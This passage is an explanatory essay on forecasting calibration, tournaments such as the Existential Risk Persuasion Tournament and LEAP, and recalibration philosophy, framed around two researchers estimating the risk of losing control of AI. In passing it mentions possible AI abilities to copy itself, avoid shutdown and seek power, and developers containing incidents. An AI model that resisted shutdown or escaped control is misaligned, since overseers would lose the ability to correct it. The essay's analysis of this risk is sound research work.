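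Lifland also examined particular mistakes. One was relying on a simple model in which immunity would soon end the COVID-19 pandemic, which led Lifland to underestimate new waves repeatedly. Another was badly underestimating progress on two AI benchmarks, as most forecasters did. Lifland then moved the median forecast for when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI models reached gold-medal level in 2025, so the correction was in the right direction but too small.

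Lifland also questioned good results. Lifland ranked high on one leaderboard partly by answering almost every question for a year. On another site, Lifland's lead over the typical forecaster was somewhat inflated because Lifland sometimes chose questions where the crowd seemed badly wrong.

### Whether training and feedback help

A researcher can use a log of forecasts to measure their calibration, but keeping one may not improve their calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. The volunteers received regular scores, yet those who had taken part for three years were no better calibrated than those in their first year.

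Training did make a difference. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and gave some of them an hour of training first. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and beware of overconfidence. It also included a quiz that compared their confidence with their accuracy.

| Group | Average confidence | Forecasts right | Overconfidence, in points |
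|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the benefit did not appear to fade over the roughly nine months of a forecasting year. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who studied the same series of tournaments, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

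These volunteers were unusually well calibrated even without training, and Moore and colleagues could not tell which part of the training helped. Unlike Ruth's group, the teams consisted of strangers whose only shared task was to be accurate, so they had no friendships or careers to protect by agreeing.

Forecasters were right 84% of the time when they were completely certain and 90% of the time when they were 95% confident. The boldest forecasts did worst when people made them long before the outcome.

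Calibration training seems mainly to make people less confident, rather than better at sensing when they are right. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts on city populations before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. Before the course, the analysts' 90% confidence ranges were too narrow, but they were underconfident about true-or-false statements. After it, their ranges were better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the statements. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general shift toward caution fits both changes.

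*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* found a similar result with a different method. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images showed cancerous blood cells, first practicing with an AI that was right about 94% of the time and then working without it. During practice, a third saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another third saw corrected, more extreme probabilities, and the rest saw only its verdicts. Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and their average calibration error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. They got no better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from non-cancerous ones, so they had apparently become more cautious in general without learning which images called for caution.

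Most of those novices were overconfident, so extra caution helped them. Ruth should check her log to see whether she is overconfident or underconfident before she takes a course.

Results for feedback alone are mixed. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave one group a score after every answer and a report on its overconfidence after every block of questions. Neither that group nor a group given simpler feedback improved in calibration.

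The evidence that practice on trivia carries over to other subjects is limited but encouraging. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students each made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores, but the researchers call this only a proof of concept. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* found in a laboratory experiment that manipulating feedback on one visual task changed people's confidence on another without making them more accurate. People may therefore carry over a general level of confidence, which can be wrong for the new task.

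None of these studies tested forecasts about AI research. Martin can run a small test by taking a trivia course halfway through the year and comparing his experiment forecasts from before and after it. With about 40 forecasts in each half, he would notice only a large improvement.

### How a log can mislead its owner

An excellent score on easy questions isn't evidence that a forecaster knows the subject. A log full of 95% claims that all come true is a warning sign that the questions were too easy. The organizers of the tournament that Moore and colleagues studied left out events that they thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Ruth can also ask a colleague who doesn't know the subject to forecast some of her questions. If the colleague scores just as well, the questions were too easy to show that Ruth has special knowledge.

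Questions can also be unrepresentative even when they aren't easy. Cotra chose milestones partly because they were simple to specify, and suspects that this favored tasks that are easier for AI. Collecting only striking predictions creates the opposite problem. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it evaluated had overestimated AI's advances, but noted that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

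If a forecaster has to argue with the judge about a claim, or describes it as "basically right", the wording was probably too vague. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo concedes that the predictions about chip factories in his 2021 essay were not quantitative enough to judge. His later forecast that AI would score 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025 was easy to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project) gives the best actual score as 74.5%.

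In one of ten forecasts, Cotra gave a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. By August, AI had produced mathematics that seemed good enough, but critics doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly about the mathematics. For the other nine forecasts, a calibrated person would expect four of the five 80% tasks to be done and none of the four 20% tasks. Cotra's Brier score for all ten would then be 0.16 if the paper counts as done and 0.10 if it doesn't.

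Two AI models helped Cotra with the grading, and one at first counted a task about making short videos as done. When Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes. A human or AI judge should have to name the evidence that settles a claim.

Missing outcomes can hide a poor record. If Martin has marked 45 of 50 claims as true and ten more are overdue, his success rate looks like 90% but could be as low as 75%. He numbers his entries so that he can't delete one unnoticed, and he counts the overdue claims at every review.

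Hindsight bias is harder to spot, because people sincerely remember having expected what happened. One sign is an explanation that doesn't appear in any notes written before the outcome. Drawing on experience rather than an experiment, *Grading your own predictions* recommends adding a dated note with one's current confidence whenever news arrives, because anyone who knows the ending will read each earlier note as either an obvious warning or irrelevant. It also recommends rereading the forecast some months after the outcome.

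Cotra could have excused a missed revenue forecast in this way. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by 12, but Cotra had misread it as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion, as forecast. Cotra still recorded a miss, having concluded that the forecast must have come from multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was already on the correct basis.

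## Judging what short-term accuracy shows about long-term risk

Suppose that by the end of 2027 Martin has 150 scored forecasts, is well calibrated and has beaten Ruth on the questions they share. He may argue that people should trust his 4% for a loss of control over her 90%. But he earned his record on questions about test results and company news that resolved within months, and his 4% covers events up to 2040. A few studies have scored people's short-term forecasts and also asked them about distant events, which gives some evidence on whether a good short-term record is a reason to trust someone's long-term forecasts.

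### The persuasion tournament

In the largest of these studies, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, Karger found that the most and least worried forecasters gave nearly the same short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential and catastrophic risks. From June to October, the participants made forecasts, wrote their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute rewarded both accuracy and reasons that made other people more accurate.

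In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, which the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of anyone's AI estimate may come from a general outlook rather than from facts about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

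By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four results in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
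| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in green technology, experts by more. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

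Ruth might reply that the experts were more accurate on the questions that matter here, the ones about AI. Dividing their probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2.2 and 3.7 for each of the four AI results, and the four ratios multiply to about 65. But the results aren't independent, because models that improve at mathematics usually improve at exams too. If they amount to one surprise rather than four, the combined ratio is closer to 3. Either ratio supports the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but not their view of whether it would kill everyone.

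Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The participants did 1.82 standard deviations better than educated members of the public. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

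The institute also compared each person's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so this compares accuracy with opinions that can't yet be checked. Still, if skill at short-term questions carried over to long-term ones, the most accurate people should lean toward the right answer, whatever it is. They showed no clear lean in either direction, but the study could have missed a small one, because with 169 people a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Using only 38 questions also makes the measure of skill imprecise, so any real link would look weaker than it is.

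### Good on benchmarks, bad on revenue

AI Digest's yearly survey, in which Cotra came third, tested people who follow AI closely. Of the 421 who took the 2025 edition, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

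| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
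| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, but they predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. That question was more closely related to catastrophic risk than any of the benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, many respondents had not expected AI to give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

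People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason is that people can agree about scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for artificial general intelligence was about 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. One of their main disagreements is over how much progress toward that goal a rising benchmark score indicates, which a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle.

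### A proof that came early

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the survey whose wording error the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct, has produced newer forecasts to check. In August and September 2025 it asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the experts' median as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave no more than about 10%.

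The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it, found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the community that maintains the proof checker Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The panel's low forecast for 2027 will still get a good score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. Its rules require that a proof be published, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. A proof released in November 2026 cannot pass before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly settle as "no". Anyone who said 10% will then score 0.01, whether they had read the rules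 or thought AI incapable of the mathematics. Mayland had read the rules, and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. Even recognition by 2030 is uncertain, because the Clay Institute took seven years to recognize the one earlier solution.

The 17 forecasters on another question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), had a median date of December 2035. The question requires an AI system "operating independently", and the Riemann hypothesis proof doesn't seem to meet that condition. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until near the end.

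The panelists' written reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Panelists who gave low forecasts often argued that the current kind of AI could not produce the deep conceptual breakthroughs these problems need. The proof is strong evidence against that claim, whatever the Clay Institute decides by 2030. Those who gave high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to solving a problem, later identified as one about fluid flow. Their conclusion held up better than this evidence, because the proof came from another company and solved a different problem.

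AI also exceeded the panel's forecast for FrontierMath. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers by 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier in 2026, where scores had been below 10% when the panel answered.

Forecasts of AI progress collected in spring 2026 already looked too low before the survey had closed. The survey, LEAP, used METR's measure of an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. LEAP asked for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives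 median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

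The forecasts therefore look too low, but nobody can say exactly by how much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of three hours could then really be anywhere from about 80 minutes to 7 hours. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a forecast of the growth rate is easier to score than a forecast of the horizon's length.

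### What one surprise can prove

The Olympiad gold medal is weak evidence that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, because a calibrated person's 2.3% forecasts should come true about once in 43 times. Someone who made 38 independent forecasts at 2.3% would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one come true. The Riemann proof is even weaker evidence against a person who said 20% for 2030, since a calibrated person's 20% forecasts should come true about one time in five.

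Together, the four AI results are fairly good evidence that superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in those years. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' own probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single cause drove them all, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The true chance is somewhere between. This does not show that superforecasters are overconfident in general, or that they will underestimate AI again. The direction of a forecaster's errors can change, as Cotra's did when her forecasts were too high for benchmarks one year and too low for AI's abilities the next.

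### Why the link to catastrophe is weak

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe, and another thinks there is no chance. Their forecasts for next year are almost the same, but over the 74 years to 2100, the first forecaster's annual risk compounds to 78%, while the second's stays at zero. Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for the second forecaster, because the first gives that outcome an 82% chance. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2 in favor of the second, so an outsider who started out 50% confident that the second was right should move to 55%.

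Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, conclude that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to check calibration against. They also say that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. More facts about present systems may therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

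Most of the settled questions are about what AI can do on tests, which is quite different from what it does in the world. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the time-horizon charts suggest. The revenue figures are evidence in the other direction, because revenue grew faster than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected.

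Knowing how fast AI will progress would settle only part of a disagreement about how much harm it will do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who shared those estimates and thought the two cases equally likely would put the overall chance at 6%. Learning for certain that progress was rapid would raise that to 10%. A change of that size can't explain why one person arrives at 0.1% and another at 20%. They must also disagree about what people and AI systems will do once the capabilities exist.

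Nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true, which distorts forecasters' incentives as well as leaving a gap in the data. Under the Brier rule, a person who gives extinction a probability of q receives a penalty of q² if humanity survives, but nobody is left to apply a penalty if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best score by answering 0%, whatever they believe, so a rule that normally encourages honesty instead encourages them to understate the risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts in this area.

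As a substitute, the persuasion tournament scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But if most forecasters share a mistake, a person can score well by predicting that mistake, so a high score doesn't show that they can predict what will happen.

### Looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for better short-term questions. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. It asked them to find the questions, mostly due to be resolved by 2030, whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project over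 eight weeks, and the concerned group spent a median of 31.

The two groups barely changed their estimates, with the concerned group's median falling from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' rising from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who did change their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

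The question expected to reduce their disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Conservation of expected evidence helps to explain why the figure is so small. If both sides think a "yes" equally likely, then on average each expects to end up where they started, and the gap between them stays the same on average too. (This assumes that the concerned person remains the more concerned of the two after either answer.) For a crux to narrow the gap on average, they must disagree about how likely it is. If the concerned person gives "yes" a probability of a, the skeptic gives it b, and an outsider takes the midpoint, the expected narrowing is

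½ × (a − b) × (the concerned person's swing + the skeptic's swing)

where a person's swing is their probability of catastrophe after a "yes" minus their probability after a "no".

Ruth and Martin can try this with the public trial of safety training. Ruth earlier gave it a 15% chance of success and Martin gave it 70%, each assuming they were right. Once they allow for being wrong, Ruth puts the overall chance at 20.5% and Martin at about 68%. If they accept each other's figures, the result would change their beliefs about a loss of control as follows.

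| Result | Ruth | Martin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 90% | 4% | 86 |
| Success | 66% | 1% | 65 |
| Failure | 96% | 11% | 86 |

If the trial fails, both become more worried by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. If we put the chance of success at about 44%, the midpoint of their forecasts, the trial should narrow the expected gap by 9.5 points, to 76.5. That is 11% of their disagreement, about twice the share for the institute's best crux, and the reduction is that large only because each has agreed to use the other's figures.

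The study also showed that progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy made weak cruxes, although people argue about them constantly. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways, so an answer that changed one group's view would often not change the other's. One question that mattered to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. It is reasonable to change your view because your peers changed theirs if they learned something new, but a person who also counts that new evidence directly will count it twice.

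Much of the disagreement was about timing and general outlook. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Few events before 2030 could show which starting point is better.

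### Should a track record count?

A track record is one of the few ways to assess people's judgment that doesn't depend on whether you already agree with them. Supporters of using track records can point out that the tournament's participants were far more accurate than the public, and that someone who forecasts next year badly is unlikely to forecast 2100 better. On this view, alarmed researchers should reconsider their position in light of the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate.

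But a commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that the forecasting team Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford had unusually strong records, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was very small and that one blogger had happened to single it out. Still, it shows that trusting the best forecasters leads to different estimates depending on who counts as the best.

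The opposing argument is that forecasting distant catastrophes takes a different skill. Superforecasters earned the title on short-term questions, where things usually stay the same. A habit of expecting little change would make them accurate on those questions but wrong if a catastrophe were coming. The skeptics in the institute's study, in turn, doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting, and the concerned group put more weight on such arguments. Neither habit has a tested record on events like these. The institute leaves open how far people should trust a group's estimate for 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.

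The near-zero correlation favors the people who doubt track records, though 38 questions are too few to settle the dispute. A bad record probably deserves more weight than a good one. If Ruth's 90% claims about next year come true only 70% of the time, she has no reason to think her 90% claim about 2040 is any more reliable. If 90% of them come true, she has shown that she can judge her uncertainty on questions with quick feedback, but her claim about 2040 won't get quick feedback.

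### What near questions can still test

Short-term forecasts can test particular steps in an argument about long-term risk. A researcher first sorts their scored forecasts by the step each one bears on: what AI can do, how people and institutions respond, or whether harm follows. They compare the accuracy of each group with that of two rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the trend. They then ask whether someone with the opposing view of long-term risk would have made the same forecasts. If so, even an accurate record can't favor either view.

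Suppose that 130 of Martin's 150 forecasts are about test results and benchmarks, 16 are about companies and laws, and four are about harm. His Brier score on the first group is 0.15, and extending the trend would have scored 0.14. He is well calibrated, but his forecasts on those questions were no more accurate than extending the trend. He and Ruth disagree about the other two groups, and 20 forecasts are too few to judge him by. Next year he should write fewer forecasts about benchmarks and more about whether developers keep control when something goes wrong.

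Smaller harms are worth including because people will survive to check the forecasts. LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. Ruth and Martin can each forecast the yearly number of serious incidents and how quickly developers contain them. Ruth should worry less about an incident that lasts 30 days if incidents become common and developers always contain them within hours, while Martin should worry more if containment takes longer every year.

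No study has shown that sorting a record like this improves long-term forecasts. Small failures also may not resemble large ones. For example, a developer could contain a thousand weak systems and still lose control of a strong one. The method also depends on companies reporting their incidents.

The tournament's next set of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would be more evidence that the experts judged the speed of AI progress better. The institute will also be able to check whether the people who did well on the questions that settled by 2025 did well again over eight years. That is still far short of 2100, but it would be the first direct measurement of whether this kind of skill lasts.

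## Deciding how far to change the confidence

Suppose Martin's log had gone less well, and both researchers had proved overconfident. The claims Ruth held at 90% came true 75% of the time, and the claims Martin held at 99% came true 90% of the time. They now know they have been too sure in general, but they still have to decide what this means for their views on losing control of AI.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

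Philosophers often discuss this problem through a case that Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, credits to Adam Elga. A pilot flying to Hawaii wonders whether she has enough fuel. Her instrument readings are enough to determine the answer, and she calculates that she has enough. Ground control then warns her that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only 50% of the time.

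Calibrationism is the view that her confidence should match her expected reliability, so she should now be 50% confident that she has enough fuel. If ground control had said 60%, she should be 60% confident.

The view also needs what Schoenfield calls Independence, the requirement that a person estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning in doubt. Without it, a cocky pilot could agree that pilots are right only half the time up there, but argue that she has calculated that there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times when the pilot is right. Ruth would make the same mistake if she dismissed her poor record by reasoning that AI control will fail, so this forecast must be one of her good ones.

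It is still odd that the warning changes the pilot's mind, because a lack of oxygen has no effect on the amount of fuel. Ye makes the same point in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* about a detective who learns that a drug has made his judgment no better than a coin flip. The fingerprints and testimony point to the suspect just as strongly as before. A colleague who had reached the same conclusion without taking the drug would have no reason to change it. The detective seems to have a reason, but it is hard to say why if his evidence is as good as before.

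### The recalibration rule

Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, gives a rule for making the correction. Let q be a claim and x the person's confidence in it. Let y be the objective probability that q is true when this person holds it at x. Then

P(q, given that P(q) = x and PR(q given P(q) = x) = y) = y

where P is the person's own probability and PR is the objective one. In words, if claims you hold at x come true at rate y, move to y.

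Roush derives the rule from two assumptions: that a rational person's confidence levels obey the laws of probability, and a version of David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which people should match their confidence to what they take the objective probabilities to be. The original judgment still counts because it determines which y applies. Someone may be overconfident when 99% sure but well calibrated when 60% sure, so no single discount suits everything they believe.

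Under this rule, Ruth's 90% estimate of the risk becomes 75%. Martin first put the risk at 1%, which means he was 99% sure that developers would keep control. That 99% becomes 90%, so his estimate of the risk rises to 10%. (He has since moved to 4%. To correct that figure, he would need to know how often the claims he holds at 96% turn out to be true.) The same kind of correction lowers Ruth's estimate of the risk by 15 points and raises Martin's tenfold. Asking AI researchers to be less confident can therefore lead some to worry less and others to worry more.

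How far Ruth should change her confidence also depends on the size of her record. If her 75% comes from 15 true claims out of 20, long-run rates from about 53% to 89% would fit it reasonably well. If it comes from 75 out of 100, the range is about 66% to 83%. With the smaller record, she should probably move her confidence only part of the way to 75%, unless she already had other reasons to think she was overconfident.

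### Does the record apply to this belief?

Roush's y is the probability of one particular claim, but Ruth can only count how often other claims came true. Most of her log concerns experiments and company news that she could check within months, and in the persuasion tournament there was almost no link between people's accuracy on such questions and their views of long-term risk. She may reasonably doubt that her record is a good guide to her accuracy about 2040.

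Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that it does. If it applies, she should be at 75%. If it doesn't, she assumes she should stay at 90%. The result is

0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 90% = 82.5%.

The second half of this calculation uses 90% for the case where Ruth's record doesn't apply. She would then have no measurement of her reliability on this question, so she needs some other reason to think that when she is 90% sure of a claim like this, it is true about 90% of the time.

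The pilot faces the same difficulty when the warning is less precise. In Roush's version, the pilot starts 99% sure and then thinks there is a 50% chance that her calculations were unreliable. Roush supposes that, if they were, the right figure could be anything from 0% to 100%, which averages to 50%. The pilot's new confidence is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50% = 74.5%. If she thinks the chance that she was unreliable is 70%, her confidence should drop to about 65%. If she knows which way hypoxic pilots tend to err, she should replace the 50% average with a figure that reflects this.

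The table shows how much this choice matters to Ruth and Martin, if each thinks there is an even chance that their record applies.

| Probability of losing control if the record does not apply | Ruth's result | Martin's result |
|---|---|---|
| Their original estimates (90% and 1%) | 82.5% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 47.5% | 15% |
| 5% | 40% | 7.5% |

Ruth might defend her 90% by saying that she has thought about AI control for two years but writes the forecasts in her log quickly, which would help only if the extra thought had made her more accurate. In Oskamp's experiment, extra information mostly made people more confident. There is also a case for going below 75%, because she gets quick feedback on experiments and none on catastrophes, so her judgment may well be worse on the question she cares about most.

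### When nobody agrees on a base rate

How often a person's "yes" is correct depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the answer to such questions is "yes". Suppose Ruth reaches the right answer 75% of the time, whether that answer is "yes" or "no". If the answer to half the questions is "yes", 75% of her "yes" answers are correct. If the answer to only one in ten is "yes", 25% of them are correct, because she wrongly says "yes" to more of the many "no" questions than she rightly does to the few "yes" ones. The success rate in her log will therefore mislead her about loss of control if it is much rarer than the events she usually forecasts.

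The base rate can outweigh a good record. In an extreme example from Roush, a friend who is good at splitting restaurant bills announces that each person owes $500. Unless the restaurant is much fancier than it looks, the friend has made a mistake this time, and their general skill is hardly a reason to believe the figure.

Skeptics and worried researchers disagree about which kinds of past events to count when estimating the chance of losing control over AI. Using 50% as a neutral starting point doesn't avoid the choice, because the figure depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the outcomes are "control" and "loss of control", treating them as equally likely gives 50% for each. Someone who divides loss of control into brief and lasting losses, and treats all three outcomes as equally likely, gets 33% for a lasting loss.

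One substitute is the median estimate of a mixed panel, provided Ruth picks the panel before she knows what its members think. Another is her own 60% from before she joined her group. Neither is neutral, since panels and earlier selves have biases too. The most honest option is to work out the answer for several base rates and report them all. Ruth could say that her figure is 75% if this question resembles those in her log, and nearer 25% if only one such fear in ten comes true. This is less satisfying than a single number, but it lets a critic see which assumption to dispute.

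### Schoenfield's dilemma

The calibrationist also has to say which claim the corrected confidence applies to. Suppose the pilot mistakenly concludes from her instruments that she has enough fuel, when they indicate that she doesn't. She then learns that pilots in her condition are right 60% of the time. She should be 60% confident that she has enough fuel under the version of calibrationism based on her judgment, but 60% confident that she doesn't under the version based on her evidence. Schoenfield argues that neither version works as a theory of rational belief.

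The judgment version makes it too easy for a belief to count as rational. Suppose someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and concludes that the next flip will be tails. Under the judgment version, they should be confident because of their record, so this silly belief counts as rational.

The evidence version can lead a person to correct the same error twice. Suppose a parent is 80% sure that their child will win a dance competition, and learns that they always overrate their children's chances by 20 points. They should drop to 60%. But a principle in the spirit of the evidence version lets them reason that the evidence must support 60%, and that their confidence should be 20 points below what the evidence supports, or 40%. The evidence version is also hard to follow, because someone who could tell what their evidence supported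 would not need the correction.

Schoenfield's tentative solution is to treat calibrationism as a principle of reasoning, which tells people what step to take next in their thinking, rather than as an account of what their evidence supports. The judgment version suits this role. Ruth can then move from 90% to 75% without claiming that the evidence supports 75%. She should examine her reasons before adjusting the number, because the adjustment does not fix a bad argument.

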